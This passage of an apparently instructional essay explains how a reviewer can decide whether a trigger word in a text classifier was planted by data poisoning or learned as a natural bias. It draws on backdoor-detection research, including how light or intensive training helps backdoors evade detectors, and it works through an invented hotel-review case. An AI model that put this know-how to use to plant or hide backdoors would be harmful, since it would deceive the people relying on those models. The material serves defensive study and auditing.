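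Reviewers can also replace "he" with "she". If the sentence still triggers the attack, the model has learned a phrase rather than an association with men. The paper's measures of success don't include this comparison, so it isn't clear that the attack planted a gender bias.

The paper doesn't test defences, but the data audit should work well because the attack uses false labels. A comparison model should help too, because ordinary film reviews don't seem to produce this effect. When the researchers poisoned only 1% of IMDb, the sentence flipped none of RoBERTa's predictions.

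### Why a test needs assumptions

In these cases a reviewer loses some checks and keeps others. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make a more general argument, using image classifiers as examples. It has five steps:

1. **A trigger is a feature like any other.** They define a feature as a function that returns 1 if an input contains some pattern and 0 if it doesn't. A planted trigger fits this definition as well as a cat's ears do.
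2. **Untouched data contain features that work as triggers.** Adding a tennis ball to a photo can make a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, answer "tennis ball". Antlers push CIFAR-10 pictures towards "deer".
3. **An attacker can plant a feature that looks natural.** Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto cat photos without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other photos then pushed the predictions towards "cat".
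4. **Recognizing the hats as foreign requires knowledge of the untouched data.** Statistical methods for finding planted data points usually assume that the rest of the data follow a known pattern, such as a bell curve. Nobody has a description like that for photographs.
5. **A defender who assumes nothing about the data or the attack therefore can't separate the two cases.**

Suppose 40 positive reviews in a training set contain the word "seriously", either because 40 people happened to write it or because an attacker added it. If the resulting files are identical, training on them in exactly the same way gives identical models. Any test that uses only the data and the model must then give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

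Bayes' rule shows where assumptions come in:

odds of "planted" after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if planted) ÷ P(evidence if natural)

If the evidence is equally likely under an attack and a natural bias, the odds of an attack don't change. If the word is "cf", the evidence strongly favours an attack, because hardly anyone writes "cf" in a review. But that judgement relies on an assumption about how people write, and therefore about the untouched data.

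The fourth step is therefore weaker for text than for images. Word frequencies in books and other reviews give a fair idea of what untouched text looks like, so the argument matters most for common words in plausible sentences. The argument also doesn't cover evidence from outside the data and the model. Even if the texts can't settle the question, an older copy of the dataset could, or a record that one account submitted all 40 reviews.

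Khaddaj and colleagues also identify the assumptions behind existing defences, and how each can fail:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples have unusual representations | An attacker who knows the defence can make them look ordinary |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The attacker can choose something else, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | Some clean-label attacks break this rule |
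| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features are rare |

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption: that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure strength by how much one more training example with the feature changes the model:

g(k) = average margin, on examples with the feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it

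s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The margin here is measured in favour of the label recorded in the training data, so it is negative if the model scores another label higher. Suppose a trigger appears in 20 training texts, and its margin rises from −4 when training includes none of them to +4 when it includes all of them. Its average strength is then 8/20, or 0.4 per text. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some minimum amount, than every other equally common feature at a chosen point, such as when training includes half the examples.

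They give two reasons to assume that the planted trigger is the strongest feature. First, in a successful attack, the trigger shouldn't produce the target label without poisoned examples but should with all of them. This means g rises from a low g(0) to a high final value, so s must be large somewhere in between. Second, if a different feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a defence to flag the planted one first.

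To test the assumption, they trained 100,000 small image classifiers per attack for eight attacks, giving each classifier a random part of the data. In seven attacks, their estimates of strength ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the remaining attack, which poisoned 5% of the images and gave them false labels, the figure was only 61%. Half of the poisoned images were enough to teach the trigger fully, so adding more had no effect and the trigger's strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% raised the figure to 99%.

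Those estimates used knowledge of which images were poisoned. Without that knowledge, the search ranked poisoned images above clean ones between 74% and 96% of the time, which was still accurate enough for a defence. After Khaddaj and colleagues removed the highest-scoring images and retrained, accuracy on images with the trigger was 83% to 85% for all eight attacks, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

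For a reviewer of text classifiers, I think the assumption has three main problems.

The first reason shows only that s is large at some point, which may not be the point where the defender measures it, as the attack with 5% poisoning demonstrated. It also requires g(0) to be low, which is not the case if the trigger is a word such as "magnificent" that already counts as evidence. An attack that spreads its effect over many words may have no single word that stands out.

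Cost is another problem. If fine-tuning a text classifier took one minute, training 100,000 of them one after another would take 69 days.

The most serious problem is that every dataset has a strongest feature, whether or not anyone attacked it. The defence removes a fixed share of the examples, so it would also remove images from clean data. This may be acceptable to someone who wants a safer model, but a reviewer still can't tell from the result whether an attack took place.

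### Whether origin matters

Perhaps the reviewer doesn't need to know whether a trigger came from an attack or a natural bias. Tao and colleagues define backdoors without regard to origin and compare natural ones to vulnerabilities in ordinary software. A company fixes a security hole whether a programmer left it on purpose or by mistake. Similarly, if one word lets 90% of spam through a filter, the filter has a serious fault whatever the cause.

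This is a good argument for fixing or rejecting the model, but the word's origin still affects what else the reviewer should do. If someone planted the word, they may have planted other triggers that the scan missed. The supplier may be dishonest, or an attacker may have broken into its systems. Other models trained on the same data also need checking. If the word is a natural bias, there is much less reason to suspect the supplier, although models trained on the same data may share the bias.

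Whether a trigger was planted or arose naturally also affects how likely someone is to use it. Whoever planted a trigger already knows it and probably intends to use it, while a natural trigger can be used deliberately only if someone finds it. Two words with the same flip rate can therefore pose different risks. The flip rate may be enough to reject a model, but deciding whether to accept the same supplier's next model also requires knowing whether the trigger was planted.

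### Triggers that nobody planted in a poisoned model

A trigger can also be neither planted nor natural. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) found that poisoned image classifiers also react to triggers that nobody planted. They altered images until a smoothed version of the classifier changed its prediction, then had a person pick out suspicious patches of colour and try them as triggers.

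In all six of the main ImageNet settings, a substitute patch worked better than the planted patch. In one five-class classifier, for example, the substitute succeeded on 89% of images, compared with 73% for the planted patch. The substitutes often looked quite different from the planted patches.

Sun and colleagues worried that their own experience might have helped them choose good patches, so they also asked 15 people with basic knowledge of machine learning to judge 50 classifiers. The five who used the new method were right 89% of the time about which classifiers were poisoned. Another five, who saw only which parts of an image had influenced the prediction, were right 52% of the time. Patches made with the new method succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% of the time on clean ones. The groups were small and the method works only for patch triggers, but the difference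 is large.

Something similar happens in text, as when "truthful" worked in place of the planted word "honest". A reviewer who looked up "truthful" in the training data might find only innocent texts and attribute its effect to natural bias, although the effect came from the attack. Comparing against a clean model would help correct the mistake, because the word should have little effect there. Removing only the planted word from incoming texts wouldn't make the poisoned model safe, since an attacker could use a substitute.

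*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that work only for someone with a secret key, unlike natural weaknesses, which anyone could exploit. Sun and colleagues therefore generalize too far when they conclude that poisoned classifiers have no secret backdoors, on the grounds that anyone with access to the model can find a working trigger.

Their results on clean classifiers also need some caution. They found no strong triggers, but Tao and colleagues found many in clean models by searching differently, so another search may succeed where one finds nothing.

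### How intensively the attacker trained the backdoor

Detection also depends on how thoroughly the model has learned its backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested PICCOLO, DBS and a meta classifier, which learns to recognize backdoored models from statistics of their weights. They used 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models, while DBS and the meta classifier each caught 69%.

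The researchers then planted backdoors in RoBERTa classifiers with light, ordinary or intensive training. In 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger type and detector, both light and intensive training made the backdoors harder to detect than ordinary training did. In one case, the meta classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. PICCOLO detected almost none of the backdoored SST-2 models, even those given ordinary training.

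Light and intensive training cause different problems for trigger inversion. A lightly trained model may react to the trigger too weakly for the detector to recognize a backdoor. In an intensively trained model, phrases close to the trigger have almost no effect, so the optimizer has nothing to guide it closer. Yan and colleagues support this with measurements of the loss, a score that is low when the model confidently gives the target label. At the true trigger, the loss was about 0.6 after ordinary training and 5.0 after light training. They stopped light training when the trigger worked about 70% of the time, and a loss of 5.0 is surprisingly high for that success rate.

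A vocabulary scan should cope better with intensive training, at least for single-word triggers, because it tries every word and doesn't rely on similar words to find the trigger. Light training is a bigger problem, because a planted word with a flip rate of 70% could rank below many natural triggers. A reviewer who checks only words with flip rates of 80% or more would miss it.

Trigger phrases could be hard to find after intensive training. If the model reacts only to the complete phrase, none of the individual words will stand out in the ranked list, so a reviewer will have no fragment from which to reconstruct the phrase.

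## A review worked from ranked list to verdict

The following case and its figures are invented, although the figures resemble those in published experiments. A travel website has downloaded a free BERT classifier from a small company to sort hotel reviews into positive and negative. An automatic scanner flags the model. A reviewer then runs a vocabulary scan and retests the strongest words on 200 new reviews for each label.

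| Rank | Positive to negative | Flip rate | Negative to positive | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | filthy | 94.0% | parcel | 83.0% |
| 2 | disgusting | 92.5% | immaculate | 71.0% |
| 3 | bedbugs | 91.0% | superb | 46.5% |
| 4 | carpet | 88.5% | faultless | 44.0% |
| 5 | avoid | 87.0% | delightful | 41.5% |
| 6 | appalling | 86.5% | loved | 38.0% |
| 7 | rude | 84.0% | exceptional | 36.5% |
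| 8 | mould | 82.5% | spotless | 35.0% |
| 9 | worst | 81.0% | wonderful | 31.5% |
| 10 | refund | 79.5% | charming | 28.0% |

For a baseline, the reviewer inserts 200 random words. Their median flip rate is 4% from positive to negative and 1% from negative to positive, so negative reviews are harder to flip. Most of the listed words are plain praise or complaint, but three need a decision:

- "Immaculate" is praise, but it is much stronger than "superb", the next word of praise. An attacker could have picked it because it looks harmless.
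- "Carpet" is neutral and common in hotel reviews, yet it ranks among the harshest criticism.
- "Parcel" is neutral, has little to do with hotels, and has no related words near it. It also works in the direction where strong harmless words should be rare.

### What the alarm is worth

"Parcel" looks planted, but how likely that is also depends on how common backdoors are among models like this one. Suppose the scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If p is the share of models that have a backdoor, then:

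share of alarms that are correct = 0.90p ÷ (0.90p + 0.05(1 − p))

Among 10,000 models, 100 of which are backdoored, the scanner flags 90 of the backdoored models and 495 clean ones, so about 15% of its 585 alarms are correct. The last column shows the same calculation with a false-alarm rate of 20.9%, which one scanner had on public models.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Correct alarms, 5% false-alarm rate | Correct alarms, 20.9% false-alarm rate |
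|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 81% |
| 10% | 67% | 32% |
| 1% | 15% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.4% |

Benchmarks resemble the first row. Reese and colleagues report that the TrojAI test team trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. That split is sensible for comparing scanners, but few buyers expect half of the models they download to be poisoned. The programme's main detection measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a scanner scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one. It doesn't depend on how common backdoors are, so even a high value doesn't determine what share of alarms will be correct in practice.

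The 5% false-alarm rate in the example is a common design target. *MM-BD* (2022), a scanner for image classifiers, sets its threshold to give that rate in theory, and the paper lists three other scanners that use the same level. The paper warns that the real rate can differ because the scanner estimates what normal results look like from very few numbers. It has nine numbers for a classifier with ten classes, and would have only one for a classifier with two.

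One of those three scanners is Neural Cleanse, which uses trigger inversion on image classifiers. *SecurityNet* (2023) ran it on public benchmark models, and it flagged 20.9% of those trained on CIFAR-10 and 13.7% of those trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The researchers inspected the recovered triggers and concluded that every alarm was false. They are probably right about most of the alarms, but a well-disguised trigger might have passed the same inspection.

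A false-alarm rate can also depend on how developers trained the clean models. When Khilar trained six clean models with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), the published method flagged two of the six as backdoored. Rescaling the weight changes before comparing them removed both false alarms. A reviewer should therefore ask which clean models a scanner's developers used to measure its false-alarm rate.

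The 90% detection rate may also be optimistic, since benchmarks tend to include only backdoors that work well. Reese and colleagues reran detectors on models whose triggers had lower attack success rates. On question-answering models, ROC-AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. But on larger language models, where four teams' detectors had been perfect, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. That test used only 12 models with weak backdoors.

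### When several scanners agree

In the example, one alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. If a second scanner were equally good and made its mistakes independently, alarms from both would raise a 1% prior probability of a backdoor to 77%.

The TrojAI results suggest that scanners often make the same mistakes. Reese and colleagues counted the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of clean models. If six scanners each misjudged a random 10% of clean models, only about 1.6% of clean models would be misjudged by three or more scanners.

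The fifth round is the most relevant to text. At least half of the teams misjudged 36 of its 252 clean models, and half of those 36 were trained on one set of Amazon grocery reviews, although the round used eleven datasets. Reese and colleagues leave open whether the reviews gave the models natural triggers or just differed too much from the detectors' usual data. This is a reason for reviewers to measure false alarms on clean models trained on similar texts.

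In some rounds, the misjudged models had also gone through more intensive adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. But many other models with the same settings were judged correctly, so such training isn't a reason to dismiss an alarm.

In the programme's conclusions, Reese and colleagues say that statistical methods and searches for triggers in clean models helped to overcome false alarms, but they also call the problem persistent and list a reliable way to separate planted from natural triggers as future work. The second assessment fits their evidence better, because they identified which clean models caused false alarms but did not establish why.

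### The checks, in order of cost

The reviewer first checks where the file came from. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public model, plants a backdoor and uploads the result under a similar name. The website's copy matches the company's original, which rules out that kind of attack, but the company or its data could still have introduced a backdoor. The reviewer sets the prior probability of a backdoor at 1%, so the alarm raises it to 15%.

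The next checks, from cheapest to most expensive, give these results:

| Check | immaculate | carpet | parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified reviews among new ones that already contain the word | 9 of 30 | 9 of 50 | 10 of 12 |
| Flip rate on another company's hotel-review model | 66% | 72% | 1.5% |
| Flip rate on a hotel-review model with different training data | 58% | 47% | 1% |
| Flip rate on a restaurant-review model | 49% | 6% | 1% |
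| Strongest phrase built around the word | not tried | "stained carpet", 96% | "left a parcel", 99.5% |
| Similarity to real target-label texts (C in *CSO-LLM*) | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Positive and negative training reviews with the word | 412 and 21 | 96 and 618 | 131 and 9 |

The model misclassifies only 18% of ordinary positive reviews that already contain "carpet", although inserting the word flips 88.5%. This suggests it learned the word from normal use. "Parcel" has about the same effect in real sentences as when the reviewer inserts it, which points towards a planted trigger. That comparison rests on only 12 reviews, though, so the true share misclassified could be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

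**Comparison models.** "Immaculate" works on all three models and beats "superb" on each, so the reviewer stops worrying about it. "Carpet" works only on the hotel models, so the cause is probably in hotel reviews, although someone could have poisoned a public collection that both companies used. "Parcel" has no more effect than a random word.

The reviewer guesses that this last result would occur 95% of the time with a planted word and 20% of the time with a natural one that only this model had picked up. These guesses multiply the odds of a backdoor by 4.75, raising its probability from 15% to 46%. That is far from proof, even though "parcel" has failed on every other model.

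**Phrases and internal measurements.** Other words with similar flip rates have C values between 0.21 and 0.38, so "parcel" stands out but "carpet" doesn't. "Stained carpet" is ordinary criticism, while "left a parcel" is unrelated to a hotel's quality. These results are also evidence of an attack, but the reviewer doesn't multiply the odds again because the scanner may have raised its alarm based on much of the same evidence.

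The company sends its 24,000 training reviews, half of them positive. The reviews that mention carpets are varied and correctly labelled, and guests mostly bring up a carpet when it is dirty. Of the 131 positive reviews that contain "parcel", 120 are actually complaints that include the sentence "We left a parcel." If an attack were only a thousand times more likely than ordinary labelling errors to produce this pattern, the probability of an attack would rise from 46% to 99.9%.

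The reviewer runs the same count for the negative label to look for a second backdoor and finds no sign of one. This check is worth the small effort, because the method raised no false alarm when Raghuram and colleagues counted words for the unattacked label.

In a classifier retrained without the 120 planted reviews, "left a parcel" flips 1% of negative reviews. In one retrained without 120 random positive reviews instead, the phrase still flips 99%. The effect therefore came from the planted reviews, not the pre-trained model.

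### Bias, attack or undecided

| Verdict | Evidence required | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The word works on independent comparison models, or varied and correctly labelled training texts explain its effect | Repair the model if outsiders could exploit the word |
| Attack | The word or phrase works, and there is a trace that ordinary data collection would hardly leave, such as one sentence in many falsely labelled texts | Reject the model and trace the source |
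| Undecided | The evidence conflicts, or a decisive piece is missing | Name the missing evidence, set a deadline and limit the model's use |

"Immaculate" and "carpet" are biases. "Immaculate" is real evidence of a good hotel, so the website's owners may choose to keep that bias. The "carpet" bias is worth fixing, because a competitor who found it could lower a hotel's rating by adding one harmless word to otherwise favourable reviews. The obvious fix is to add positive reviews that mention carpets, retrain and scan again.

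Repairs of this kind seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. Tao and colleagues report a loss of less than 2% after retraining models to resist natural triggers. In *DECK* (2022), a similar method removed all 14 false alarms that the leading TrojAI scanner had raised on a set of clean image models, and accuracy fell by 0.10% on average.

If a backdoor scanner finds nothing after a repair, that is weak evidence that the repair worked. Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors in 56 downloaded models, most of them image classifiers, while existing scanners found at most 65. The reviewer should therefore test the repaired word directly and repeat the vocabulary scan.

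In *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues argue that developers should repair a model only after detecting an attack, because repair can lower accuracy. Tao and colleagues would instead make repair part of normal training, because natural triggers are so common. Their argument is the better one for a model that strangers have a reason to manipulate, provided that the loss of accuracy stays as small as they report.

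"Left a parcel" is an attack, and repairing the model is the wrong response here. Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the share of the trigger's success they removed by the share of accuracy the model kept. The best entry on one leaderboard for language models scored 0.52, which is what a method would get for removing about half of the trigger's success without losing any accuracy.

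The website should therefore reject the model and keep an unaltered copy as evidence. The company needs to find out who supplied the 120 reviews, what else they supplied, and which other models were trained on the same data. Li and colleagues point out that a recovered trigger also helps with cleaning the training set and catching people who try to use the backdoor. If the model has already been in use, the website can search its past reviews for the phrase.

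If the company had refused to share its data, the verdict on "parcel" would have been undecided, with roughly equal chances that it was a backdoor trigger or a natural bias. The website could still have rejected the model because of the phrase's flip rate, but without good grounds for accusing the company.

An undecided verdict is useful only if the reviewer can still clear some models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that sorts models into backdoored, suspicious and clean. On its first test panel, the scanner correctly identified all three backdoored models but labeled all five clean ones suspicious. A reviewer who did the same would never clear a model, and colleagues would soon ignore the "suspicious" label.

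### How well people judge flagged words

Reviewers seem to agree well about whether a word is real evidence for a label. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), two annotators sorted strongly predictive words from sentiment and toxicity classifiers into genuine and spurious, with 96% raw agreement. They disagreed mainly about slang and abbreviations. However, raw agreement can be high by chance. Two people who each called a random 90% of the words genuine would agree 82% of the time.

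*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) used a stricter measure, the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and about 0 when their ratings have nothing in common. It was 0.72 for judgements about whether a model's most important words were shortcuts. In a batch of 25 words, judgements based on five sample sentences matched judgements based on every sentence containing the word 84% of the time. Five sentences are enough according to the paper, but a mismatch on about one word in six is a good reason to read more when a word could lead to an accusation.

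Recognizing a planted trigger is harder. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) showed images that various tools had reconstructed from backdoored image classifiers to 1,000 people, and asked them to pick the true trigger from eight options. No tool made every trigger easy to recognize. Reese and colleagues describe a later competition with the same format, in which 92% of participants recognized one tool's picture of a clownfish but only 3% recognized its picture of an apple. Guessing would have given 12.5%, so the apple picture misled people.

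Participants in both surveys chose among possible triggers and didn't have to decide whether a trigger existed. The study by Sun and colleagues comes closer to testing that decision, since its participants judged whether image classifiers were poisoned. Their accuracy depended heavily on the tool they used. TrojAI's evaluation doesn't show how well people make this decision, because the organizers wanted to measure automated scanners and deliberately kept people from inspecting the test models.

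None of these studies had people judge whether a flagged word in a text classifier was planted or learned, so reviewers' accuracy at this is unknown. High agreement wouldn't show that the judgments were accurate, because two reviewers could easily agree that "tomatoes" looks planted and both be wrong.

Sun and colleagues nevertheless argue for keeping a person involved, because an attacker can design a trigger to evade any fully automatic filter. This seems right, but people can be too quick to explain what a scanner has flagged. Once "parcel" tops a list, a reviewer can easily imagine an attacker choosing it, or hotel guests collecting parcels at reception.

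These studies weren't designed to measure that kind of hindsight, but a reviewer can easily guard against it. Someone else mixes the suspicious words with words of similar frequency that have no effect on the model. Two reviewers then sort the mixed list separately, without seeing the flip rates. If they find the harmless words suspicious just as often, their suspicion of "parcel" means little.

### A checklist for the reviewer

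1. Check where the model came from, and write down a prior before looking at the ranked list.
2. Retest the top words on new texts, with random words as a baseline for each direction.
3. Have two people sort the words, mixed with harmless ones.
4. Test the doubtful words in ordinary sentences and on several comparison models.
5. Try to complete neutral words into phrases, and measure their effect inside the model if the weights are available.
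6. Ask for the training data, read the texts that contain the word, and retrain without them if the verdict still depends on it.
7. Choose a verdict, and say what new evidence would change it.

The record should identify the exact model file and include both ranked lists, the test texts, the scanner's settings and the source of its false-alarm rate. It should also give the prior and the reasons for it, the result of every check (including those that counted against the verdict), and any disagreement between the reviewers. If another model from the same company has "parcel" on its list, the next reviewer can then start from this evidence instead of a prior of 1%.
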